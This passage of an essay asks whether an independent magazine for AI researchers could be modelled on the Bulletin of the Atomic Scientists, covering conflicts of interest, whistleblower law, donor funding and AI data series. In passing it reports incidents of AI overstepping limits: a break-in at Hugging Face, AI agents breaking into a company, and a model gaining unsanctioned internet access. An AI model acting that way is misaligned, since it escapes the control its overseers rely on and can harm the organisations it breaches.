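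A paired debate can make a fringe view look as respectable as the mainstream one, as happened for years when newspapers set climate scientists against people who denied that the planet was warming. This is less of a risk with AI because researchers have no comparable consensus. An editor could still print the latest survey figures next to the articles to show how common each view is. A series of debates between Hinton and LeCun would also leave out the many researchers who worry most about misinformation or surveillance, so those researchers would need pages of their own.

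The Bulletin could treat the danger of nuclear weapons as given and let its authors argue about remedies. An AI magazine would have to let its authors argue about the danger itself. If it treated the danger of AI as given, it would exclude LeCun and a good part of the field from the start, and readers would be right to discount any agreement they found in it.

### The parallel in 2026

Daniel Holz, who chairs the Science and Security Board, accepts the comparison with the atomic scientists. He called AI an extremely urgent threat in an American interview in September 2026, retold by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *距"灭绝"仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026). He likened AI to the power of the atom because it is a new and extraordinarily powerful technology. When told that some researchers put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, he was glad that the world could finally discuss such risks.

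Holz is a physicist who studies gravitational waves and also directs a laboratory on existential risk at the University of Chicago. Eleven days before that interview appeared, ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown* (2026) reported a different assessment from computer scientists at the same university and nearby Northwestern, who thought fears of an imminent threat to humanity were largely exaggerated but advised caution. The computer scientists are better authorities on how AI systems work, but Holz has spent more time on how societies handle catastrophic risks. A newspaper reader who sees only "Chicago scientists" in both stories can't tell that their expertise differs.

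凤凰网 also lists ways the comparison fails. A government built the bomb in secret, whereas private companies develop most AI, and AI spreads much more easily than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons have an international inspection agency, which AI lacks. The physics of bombs is well understood, while even the developers of a large AI model struggle to explain its decisions. This last difference matters most for the researchers' authority. It makes their predictions less reliable than the physicists' were, but it is also one of the better reasons for concern, and the developers are best placed to report how little they understand their own models.

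Others reject the comparison more completely. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread as gradually as electricity did, AI researchers resemble electrical engineers more than atomic scientists, and their views on human survival deserve no special attention. The dispute intensified after several company heads endorsed a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026).

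Even people who accept the parallel draw different lessons from it. Posner's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (2026) says that the Manhattan Project's scientists understood the risks better than anyone but felt powerless to limit them. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) presents the same history as proof that scientists have considerable influence, and therefore a heavy responsibility.

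Posner seems closer to the truth about 1945. The government owned the bomb, the scientists had finished it, and the Franck Report could only recommend what to do with it. AI researchers are in a stronger position because the systems they fear most do not exist yet and employers compete fiercely to hire them. They may have less authority than the physicists when they forecast a catastrophe, but they have more power to refuse to help cause it. That power will shrink if the companies succeed in automating AI research, which worried the people Field interviewed.

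## Can a venue for AI researchers be independent of companies and donors?

Many of the people best placed to warn about frontier AI work for the companies that build it. Those companies have them sign confidentiality agreements and often pay them partly in shares. A magazine that publishes them takes on their conflicts of interest. It also needs funding, which in AI tends to come from a small group of donors who have firm views on the technology and sometimes investments in it.

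### What authors promise the Bulletin

If the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists literally applied the clause on money in its contract, lab employees who own shares could not write about their own company or its rivals. Those who resign might still be barred, since former employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company allows it. The clause exempts shares held through a mutual fund, because the writer doesn't choose them. It also covers personal and business relationships, so a professor who owns no shares but consults for a lab, or is married to someone who works there, might have a conflict to declare.

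The rule on stock covers only companies that are the subject of the piece. A lab employee could probably sign it for an article about how governments might verify a treaty, but not for one about their own lab, which is the subject they know best.

The secrecy clause requires writers to declare that no confidentiality agreement restricts the work, which is a problem for nearly everyone at a frontier lab. On a generous reading, the clause concerns only the article itself, so an employee who used only public information could still agree to it. But if that reading is wrong and the declaration is false, the employee must cover the Bulletin's losses and legal fees. Employees could protect themselves by asking their employer for permission, but that would give the company a veto over the article.

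Jacob Coxon would be a difficult case even after resigning. He left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Mills that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so the Bulletin's rule would bar him from writing about either company.

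That rule seems too strict. It is meant to stop writers from promoting companies they own shares in, and someone who warns that a company's product may end humanity is presumably not doing that, unless the warning is itself a form of advertising. Letting shareholders criticise AI companies but not defend them would be worse, because it would bias the whole magazine against the companies. It would be fairer to let shareholders do both and to print what they own beside their names.

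### Non-disparagement agreements and whistleblower law

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused, with about $1.7 million at stake. Altman later said that he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

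A former employee who had signed the company's agreement could not truthfully have agreed to the Bulletin's clause on secrecy, and could not have told the editor why.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce bans on criticizing them over risks, and to let staff raise worries anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. That last request matters most to a magazine, but it is also the hardest for a company to grant, because the company and the employee may well disagree about whether the other channels have failed.

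American law still does little for employees who want to publish. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the main federal proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), on 15 May 2025. Its lead sponsor, Chuck Grassley, argues that severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI workers from going to Congress or federal agencies, and 22 groups have backed the bill, according to his office's *Support grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill would cover both current and former employees. Its remedies include reinstatement with double back pay, according to Legisletter's plain-language summary, *S. 1792*. As of June 2026, the bill had been in committee for more than a year.

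Passing the bill would give limited help to employees who write for a magazine. Legisletter's summary mentions warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or the employee's own boss, but not published articles. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has a similar gap. Since January 2026 it has protected certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their managers. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, sometimes also protects people who go public. But most frontier lab employees work in the United States, and someone who merely thinks that development is too fast has no breach to report.

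### Leaving and staying

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the evening of 9 September, far more than a Bulletin article could expect. People who resign dramatically can evidently reach the public without a magazine, but they might need one to be understood. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributed Coxon's alarm to three years "at the lab", although he had spent only four months at Anthropic. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what pressure to race would do later. A good editor would have asked him to make both points clear before publication.

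Some of Coxon's former colleagues agreed with him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, saw this public agreement as the main difference from earlier resignations. Hubinger's reply is good evidence that a senior employee can criticise Anthropic in public without first leaving. It is weaker evidence that a junior engineer could do the same, or that employees at other companies could.

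Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before he wrote about Coxon's resignation. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Benton thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face partly through luck. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

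On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked researchers he had trained or influenced to leave as well. He admitted that he had long played down colleagues' warnings. He said he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning", believing what let him continue the work he loved. Bengio was a university professor in those years, so a form that asks about shares and contracts would not have detected this bias. An editor therefore also needs opponents who will attack the argument itself.

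Employees have reasonable grounds for staying at AI companies. They see unreleased models, can object before a decision is final, and may expect someone less worried to replace them if they leave. Benton's point about competition weakens the second reason, because a manager who agrees with an objection may still feel unable to act on it. The first is hard to answer, because a magazine written only by former employees would rely on increasingly outdated information, even though its writers would have no conflicts of interest to declare.

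Benton chose something in between by joining METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Evaluators can know recent models well without owning a share of the company, so they would make excellent authors. But they depend on the companies for early access, which a company could withhold from an evaluator who wrote an article it disliked.

### The atomic scientists had ties too

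Conflicts of interest were also common among the physicists who knew most about nuclear weapons. They generally held security clearances, and many advised the government or consulted for weapons contractors.

Government secrecy was the first constraint on atomic scientists. In 1950 federal officials burned 3,000 printed copies of *Scientific American* and melted down the type because of an article by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, according to a MuckRock report reposted as *Read the Scientific American article the government deemed too dangerous to publish* (Winston, 2019). The following summer Bethe was back at Los Alamos working on the hydrogen bomb despite doubts about it, his colleague Richard Garwin recalled in *The Secret Hans* (2006). Garwin's part in designing that bomb stayed hidden for fifty years, even from his family, according to a New York Times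 report reposted as *Richard Garwin* (2025). Frontier AI labs enforce secrecy through contracts and shares. The government could also imprison people or revoke a security clearance, as it did with Oppenheimer's in 1954.

Advisers who kept quiet also risked having officials publicly misrepresent their confidential advice, which they could correct only by breaking confidence. *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, describes officials doing this in a chapter on missile defence. Another chapter, *The Advisor's Dilemma*, opens with Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, saying that his former colleagues afterwards looked at him as if he were an astronaut who had cut his own cord and drifted off into space.

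Going public could also cause other people to lose their access. Von Hippel writes in an obituary, *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, that President Nixon abolished his science advisory committee in 1973, probably in large part because Garwin, a member, had spoken out against his policies. Its eventual successor never had the same influence. A lab's safety staff might fear something similar if one of them published a damaging article.

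#### Bethe and Garwin

Missile defence is the hardest case for admirers of the physicists. In the late 1960s the US government planned a system, first called Sentinel and later Safeguard, to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Bethe and Garwin criticised such systems in *Scientific American* in March 1968 and became models of the independent scientist who acts as a check on the Pentagon.

Benjamin Wilson, the Harvard historian who co-wrote the Bulletin's seventieth-anniversary history, thinks this reputation is largely a myth. In the interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (Harvard University, 2025), he calls the leading advisers "very much attached" to the national security state, including successful weapons contractors. He says they always recommended more research and development. In January 2026 the Bulletin published Wilson's article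 on Bethe and Garwin. According to a newsletter summary (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), the two became public opponents of missile defence but kept doing private work on behalf of the administration's policy.

In *Strange Stability*, an essay on Wilson's book of the same name, Matias (2026) recounts how the two physicists sent *Scientific American* a draft that supported the weapon, and how the magazine's editors steered them into the article that made them famous for opposing it. The same could happen at the Bulletin, which also edits its authors heavily, or at any similar magazine. Editors who want a clear argument can make an ambivalent insider sound like a firm critic.

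Wilson's article caused a quarrel in the Bulletin, whose *Hans Bethe* archive lists replies by von Hippel, Herbert Lin, Garwin's son Tom and the historian Barton Bernstein. *Responsibility in scholarship* (Bernstein, 2026) gives the most detailed criticism of the evidence. Bernstein writes that Wilson left out the "may" when citing a 1960 advisory report, which said there "may be valid arguments" on a point about missile defence. A 1965 report that Wilson cites for its support of further development also warned, near the start, that deployment might be to the country's long-term "net disadvantage".

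Bernstein's best evidence is a July 1969 letter in which Garwin urged every US senator to oppose Safeguard and told them, in the third paragraph, that he had contributed to the concepts behind the system. This is hard to reconcile with the claim of concealment, at least for Garwin in 1969. Bernstein also doubts that Garwin, who worked for IBM, consulted for any outside defence contractor after about 1952. The case is less clear for Bethe, who did have financial ties to contractors, though Bernstein sees no reason to assume they shaped his opinions.

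Nobody can settle Bethe's motives, and outsiders can't recheck the documents because the government has since closed his papers on national security grounds. Readers in 1968 would not have needed to judge his motives if the magazine had printed a short note on whom he advised and who paid him. Garwin's letter to the senators came sixteen months later and went to different people.

The Bulletin's present contract would have excluded both men. To hold clearances, they had to accept restrictions on what they published, and Bethe's consulting would probably have broken the clause on money. Rules written for journalists, if applied literally, would exclude the kind of author who made the Bulletin worth reading, as well as most of the AI researchers a new magazine would want.

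Matias suspects that "well-funded luminaries" who warn about future AI catastrophe may be trying to recreate something like the military-industrial complex, with its secure jobs. He also concedes that calls for independent evaluation of AI, including his own, are partly arguments about who should be paid. Wilson's point about research and development suggests that when a lab employee concludes that the answer to dangerous AI is more research at the frontier, the editor should ask for the strongest case against that conclusion, since the employer would profit from it.

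### Who pays for the Bulletin

The Bulletin had revenue of $3.5 million in the financial year that ended in June 2025. The rough amounts below are based on the shares in its annual report.

| Source | Share | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | 34% | $1,190,000 |
| Donated goods and services | 23% | $805,000 |
| Foundation grants | 19% | $665,000 |
| Earlier gifts that became available to spend | 12% | $420,000 |
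| Magazine | 8% | $280,000 |
| Other | 4% | $140,000 |

The magazine earns too little from readers to keep the Bulletin going. The 2025 fund-raising evening alone brought in more than $235,000. Its named sponsors included former California governor Jerry Brown and the bank Northern Trust, but no frontier AI lab. The Bulletin also has reserves and multi-year grants, so it could probably survive the loss of one donor.

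Benedict told Mecklin that soon after she took over the Bulletin in 2005, she did not know how she would pay the staff the next month, and that she raised about $30,000 in a week by phoning friends. Over the next few years, the Bulletin's funders included the MacArthur Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation and NATO. NATO is a nuclear alliance, so the Bulletin was taking money from an organisation whose weapons it writes about. Having several other backers would have made it easier to refuse any conditions.

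The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists links to its editorial independence policy from its website. Many American nonprofit newsrooms use a model policy from the Institute for Nonprofit News, under which the newsroom keeps full authority over its content and names its larger donors. Readers can test whether a publication keeps such a promise only by looking at what it prints about its donors and their causes.

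#### The Future of Life Institute's grant

The relevant test for AI is the Future of Life Institute's funding of The AI Power Trip, the series on how AI developers gain power. The institute's grant page, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025), lists a grant of $315,975. That is more than the magazine earns in a year and about nine per cent of the whole organisation's annual revenue, though the Bulletin may spend it over more than a year.

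The Future of Life Institute is hardly a neutral funder, since it organised the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and it lobbies governments. The grant page describes articles "investigating how AI developers gain influence and power", so the subject of the reporting was agreed before the reporters started. This doesn't mean the institute chose the conclusions. Newspapers often accept grants to cover a subject, and the influence of AI companies deserves investigation whoever pays for it. But a grant for one subject changes what a small newsroom has time to cover. The Bulletin could show its independence by also investigating how advocacy groups, including the institute, gain influence over AI policy.

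Jaan Tallinn connects several of these interests. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He also donates millions of dollars a year to AI risk work and sits on the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors.

None of this gives Tallinn control over articles, and his views on AI risk are well known. But if he still holds shares in Anthropic, the contract would bar him from writing about the company for the Bulletin. It would be odd to hold an occasional contributor to a stricter standard than a member of a board that the Bulletin consults about the Clock. Publishing a list of the sponsors' AI investments would fix this with very little effort.

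### Who pays for writing about AI

Specialist AI publications have fewer sources of money. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms and publishes Transformer. Tarbell's backers have included the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025). Coefficient Giving has also supported Asterisk and given millions to the Center for AI Safety, which funds AI Frontiers.

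Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, later joined Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. A sceptic can therefore accuse a venue that takes this money of exaggerating the dangers of AI or of going easy on Anthropic.

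The broader charge of donor capture predates most of these magazines. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was financing fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said the fellows drew attention away from present harms and towards distant catastrophes and rules that might suit the largest companies. In journalism, the worry is that one group of donors pays for the research, the advocates who publicise it and the reporters who cover both, and that readers may mistake agreement among the three for independent confirmation.

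Editors usually reply that donors have no say over what appears. Tarbell, for example, describes a firewall between its funders and its journalism, and AI Frontiers discloses who funds it. Some evidence supports them. Asterisk gave space to Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject much of what its funder believes about superintelligence, and AI Frontiers has published doubts about common fears. But editors who share their donors' assumptions don't need instructions to pass over articles that seem unlikely to interest anyone in the donors' circle, and outsiders can't see which articles were never commissioned for that reason.

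Avoiding these donors would not by itself make a publication independent. OpenAI gave the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, $5 million in 2023. Several large publishers have also licensed their articles to AI companies. Vox Media announced a deal with OpenAI less than two weeks after Vox had exposed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements. Vox published the reporting anyway, which suggests that a newsroom with other income and stubborn journalists can report critically on a company despite a commercial tie. A small magazine with one main funder would find that much harder.

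### Safeguards worth copying

A new magazine could copy the Bulletin's strict rule on shares for its own editors and staff reporters, who choose what to cover and can reasonably give up AI stock. Outside authors need a different rule, such as declaring their employer, shares, consulting work and close family ties at the top of the article, where readers would notice. Exact sums are probably unnecessary, but readers should know whether an author's shares are a token holding or most of their wealth.

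Authors could promise that the article breaks no valid confidentiality agreement and state whether their employer has seen it. An employer might reasonably check a draft for trade secrets. If it demanded changes to the argument, the editor should refuse the article or tell readers about the changes. The magazine should not copy the Bulletin's demand that authors cover its legal costs, because a former employee can't afford the costs of a dispute with a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It should instead pay for a lawyer to read such articles before publication, and donors could help by funding that work for several publications at once.

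A venue for AI researchers could also easily copy the Bulletin's separation of its boards, provided that the editor answers to neither board on individual articles. AI Frontiers could move in this direction by appointing an editor-in-chief who does not run the Center for AI Safety. The Bulletin set another good example by printing Wilson's attack and then Bernstein's criticism of the Bulletin's own reviewing, and a venue that followed it would risk little except embarrassment.

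The Bulletin's mixture of donors will be the hardest thing to reproduce. The Future of Life Institute's grant is about a tenth of the Bulletin's yearly revenue, but a grant of that size could be most of a new AI magazine's budget. A founder could cap each donor at, say, 20 per cent of income, which would require at least five donors. Donors with close ties would have to count as one, since a magazine that took a fifth of its income from the Future of Life Institute and another fifth from Tallinn would be less independent than it appeared from its accounts.

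## Can a publication built to last keep up with AI?

An old name, a long archive and famous contributors would help a new AI magazine a great deal, but they did not make the Bulletin financially secure. In 2005, at sixty years old, it nearly ran out of money, and Benedict had to phone friends for help paying the next month's wages. She told Mecklin that a former colleague at the MacArthur Foundation had suggested asking ten friends for $3,000 each, and gave the first $3,000 himself.

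Raising money for a magazine about nuclear weapons was hard after the attacks of September 2001, because American attention had shifted to terrorist groups and nuclear arsenals were "fading from the political landscape". Benedict got through the next few years partly on favours that the Bulletin's history made possible. The University of Chicago, where scientists had started the newsletter, gave it free office space, and the design firm Pentagram redrew the Clock without charge. A two-year-old magazine with no such history to draw on would probably have closed.

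### How the Bulletin changed to survive

Cathy Cranston, the chair of Benedict's board and a former publisher of the *Harvard Business Review*, thought the Bulletin should get out of "the manufacturing and shipping business", meaning print. Ending the printed edition in 2008 saved money and let readers abroad see each issue as soon as Americans did. But the editors, who were committed to print, left one by one over the move to digital, and Benedict had no editor for about three weeks. Some older readers warned her that they would leave too.

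The move worked, though slowly. The website had about 42,000 visits a month in 2013 and 236,000 by early 2020, according to a profile in the Columbia Journalism Review. Google also scanned every issue back to 1945 and put the scans online for free. Benedict used them to show libraries and publishers that the magazine was worth having.

The subject matter widened as well. The Bulletin printed an article on deliberately changing the climate in 1961, but climate became a main subject only much later. Mecklin told the Columbia Journalism Review that climate made up a quarter or 30 per cent of the magazine when he took over, and about 40 per cent by 2020, the same share as nuclear weapons. When he arrived in 2011, some board members were still arguing that covering climate diluted the mission.

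Critics of the Bulletin's expansion beyond nuclear weapons had a point, since a small staff that covers climate has less time for missiles. But a purely nuclear magazine would have depended on a subject that politicians were losing interest in. The Bulletin also kept its most specialised nuclear coverage, the Nuclear Notebook, in every issue. Nobody can know whether a narrower Bulletin would have found enough donors. A magazine devoted to loss of control over AI could face the same choice if public alarm fades for a few years.

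When nuclear weapons returned to the news, the Bulletin still had its contacts among weapons experts. In 2017, as North Korea tested long-range missiles, it published an article by Ted Postol of MIT and two German missile experts disputing claims that the country could hit the mainland United States with a nuclear warhead. A response by another specialist, David Wright, ran alongside it. Two interviews with Siegfried Hecker, a Stanford physicist who had inspected North Korea's nuclear programme in person, also drew many readers, according to the Bulletin's *Annual Report 2017*. Most experts write for the Bulletin without pay, and one former editor recalled paying a contributor with a T-shirt. A new magazine could offer better fees but would need years to build relationships like these.

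### The Nuclear Notebook

The Notebook is the best case for continuity. It grew out of a set of reference books that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, began in the 1980s because the public had no reliable source of basic facts about nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group with its own roots in the atomic scientists' movement, took over the work in 2010. The Bulletin's most respected data therefore comes from outside specialists, who write each column with money from foundations. Other experts review the draft, and the Bulletin's staff edit it, sometimes over several rounds.

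Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, explain how they arrive at an estimate. They combine three kinds of public source.

- Governments release budgets, speeches, treaty data and declassified papers.
- Journalists, think tanks and arms manufacturers publish details about particular weapons.
- Commercial satellites photograph silos, submarine bases, airfields and warhead stores.

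The researchers check each figure against several sources and, where they can, talk privately to officials. Until 2022 they could also use the total numbers of deployed warheads and launchers that Russia declared under the New START treaty to infer how many warheads each type of missile carried. Russia then stopped sharing the data, and the treaty expired in February 2026, so the researchers expect to become less confident in their estimates.

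The Nuclear Notebook puts Russia's stockpile at about 4,400 warheads. Of these, 1,796 are deployed on or near long-range missiles and bombers, 810 are long-range weapons in storage, and 1,794 are for shorter-range use. In March 2026 US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, published a figure of approximately 4,600. The two estimates are close but only partly independent. The Notebook could already match the official number for long-range weapons, but it raised its shorter-range estimate because of the announcement. It states that confidence in the shorter-range estimate is low.

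A better test came in 2010, when the Obama administration declassified the size of the American stockpile, 5,113 warheads. Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris had just drafted an estimate of 5,100. They describe the episode in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Counting nuclear warheads in the public interest* (2015). The United States releases more information than other nuclear powers, so this success is weaker evidence that their figures for Israel or Pakistan are accurate.

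The Notebook's record on China may matter more for its reputation, because researchers who have corrected an exaggerated claim are harder to dismiss as alarmists when they report a danger. In 2011 newspapers reported claims that China had as many as 3,000 warheads hidden underground. The Notebook estimated about 250, and the head of Strategic Command later agreed that the number was in the hundreds. Ten years later the same team helped to uncover a real build-up. Kristensen used a clip from Chinese state television to locate a missile training area where inflatable domes covered silos under construction. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) recounts how, within a month, Matt Korda and other researchers had looked for similar domes elsewhere and found three fields with room for 320 new silos.

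According to Korda, diplomats use the Notebook's outside estimates to talk to foreign counterparts without revealing anything classified. Analysts in India and Pakistan use it as a benchmark for the other country's arsenal. The Notebook is also free, so a reporter can check a number in minutes.

Kristensen and colleagues themselves point out a drawback of wide use, which is that reports cite one another until a guess looks like an established fact. The widely quoted tables in the yearbook of SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, summarise the Notebook's findings and come from the same authors, so a figure that appears in both places is still a single estimate.

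### What an AI notebook would count

Warheads are a good subject for a data series because each is a physical object with one purpose. AI has no single equivalent, so a similar series would have to track at least companies' computing power, what their models can do, what goes wrong and how careful the companies are. Separate groups already publish figures on each.

#### Computing power

The closest relative of the Notebook is a database of AI data centres run by Epoch AI, a research group. Its staff find sites through news reports and satellite images, then read building permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how they get from a photograph to a number of chips. They count the cooling units and fans outside a building and estimate how much heat the units can remove. Nearly all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat, so this gives the power available to the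 computers:

power for computing = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat

Dividing the estimated power by the power that each chip and its supporting equipment need gives the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the staff counted seven cooling towers and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The flow of cooling water listed in a permit works out at about 212 megawatts. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, however, the staff mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They published the mistake, which is a good sign. They expect about 80 per cent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

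Epoch AI's database has grown quickly. According to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it began with 13 American sites, covering about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46 per cent, though the true share could be between 30 and 79 per cent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that a rival model by the firm SemiAnalysis is for sale only to companies, whereas Epoch AI publishes its method.

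Even a perfect count of chips wouldn't show what they are used for, which matters most to people worried about loss of control. The same building might be used to train a dangerous model or to answer schoolchildren's questions. Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using a site, because the rental deals are secret.

#### Capabilities

The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), is a useful reference book because it covers technical performance along with the economy, medicine, education and public opinion. Its figures on capability rely heavily on tests that developers and outside evaluators choose to run, and coverage is uneven. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the latest edition, compares seven leading models. Almost all the developers reported results on common tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. On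 nine tests of safety and related qualities, most entries are blank, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has results for more than two. The companies run safety tests internally, but outsiders can't compare the results.

A test also stops being informative once every new model gets nearly full marks, so researchers need a harder one and have to start a new series of scores. The Notebook doesn't have this problem, since a warhead counts the same now as it did in 1987.

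#### Incidents

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping that AI developers would learn from failures as airlines learn from crashes. Human editors review each submission, and they recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects news stories in several languages. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026, about fourteen times the database's monthly average for 2025. The gap shows how much the count depends on how incidents are defined and collected.

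Both sources rely mainly on the press. An editor at the database told TIME that tracking failures is necessary for fixing them, but TIME notes that the rise in reported incidents partly reflects greater media attention. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 entries, found very few official responses from the companies involved. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames the law, because a lawyer suing the company would want an honest internal account of what went wrong. He suggests that governments start by collecting reports of security incidents, since companies are already used to sharing information about them.

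A simple total also gives a cloned shop website the same weight as AI agents breaking into a company. An editor would need to rate how serious each case was and explain the rating.

#### Safety practice

Twice a year the Future of Life Institute asks outside experts to grade the leading AI companies. For the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence for 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute kept 35 of the indicators from the previous edition, so readers can follow a company over time. The most useful finding, which also depends on comparison over time, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels.

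The grades are less reliable than a warhead count. The institute can't verify what companies claim, and four of the nine did not return its questionnaire. It also campaigns on the subject it measures. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's own 2025 statement against superintelligence, and one of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which helped organise the July 2026 letter on pacing. These problems don't make the grades wrong, but they give a company with a poor grade an easy excuse to ignore it. The facts behind the grades, such as the wording of a promise before and after a company changed it, would be harder to dismiss.

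A magazine wouldn't need to gather all these figures again. It could copy the arrangement behind the Notebook and offer Epoch AI or the Incident Database a regular column, with outside review and an editor who asks what the numbers don't cover. The column could run in the Bulletin itself, whose readers already know the format.

### The problem of speed

Nuclear arsenals change slowly enough for a bimonthly magazine to track. Russia planned to introduce its Sarmat missile in 2018 and was still testing it in May 2026. The Notebook's latest Russian figures date from March and appeared in the May issue, but the delay did little harm.

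AI changes much faster. The power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, it grows by about 15 per cent in the two months between issues, and a year-old figure is too low by a factor of 2.3. Model comparisons go out of date even sooner. The AI Index came out in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.5 in its tables, and by June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a much more capable model.

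Judgements about companies can date just as quickly. In its July AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all supported being able to pause, but only if their competitors stopped too, "with no company committing to move first". On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access, as it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

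The institute's sentence was still literally true, because OpenAI had made no general promise to stop before its rivals. But anyone who concluded from it that no lab would ever stop alone was proved wrong within weeks. An essay based on that conclusion, written in July for a September issue, would have been out of date before it appeared.

A publication built to last can partly keep up with AI by publishing different things at different speeds. The Bulletin already puts quick analysis on its website and longer articles in the magazine, and the International AI Safety Report has added interim updates. Epoch AI revises its database whenever new evidence arrives. But continuous revision makes figures for past years less stable. The AI Incident Database keeps adding cases from earlier years, for example, so its total for 2025 may still change. A dated edition preserves what people knew at the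 time, which makes it easier to see who was right.

A slow magazine can also choose subjects that last. The next model will not change whether a treaty on AI could be verified, or why companies hide their failures. In 1978 the meteorologist William Kellogg wrote in the Bulletin that humans were warming the planet, and according to the Columbia Journalism Review's profile, the article could almost have been written in 2020. Kellogg also criticised colleagues who wanted to say nothing until they had done more homework. Some decisions, he wrote, "depend on every scrap of insight we can muster". That is a good argument for publishing on AI before the evidence is complete, as long as the author returns to the subject when the evidence changes.

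### Is there time to earn trust?

The strongest reason not to start an institution is that it might be ready too late. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in July 2026 that this may be the last generation able to set the terms on which people and machines live together, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. Some researchers expect the decisive events within three years. The Notebook had been running for 23 years when the American government confirmed its estimate, and a new AI magazine on that timetable would earn its reputation around 2050.

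Trust need not take that long to earn. Epoch AI could check its Omaha estimate against a public permit, whereas Kristensen and Norris had to wait for a president to declassify the information they needed to check theirs. Frequent checks like this could earn a data series a good reputation in a year or two. Commentary takes longer to earn trust because many of its most important predictions concern events that have not happened. In the meantime, a new outlet could draw on the Bulletin's reputation by publishing jointly with it.

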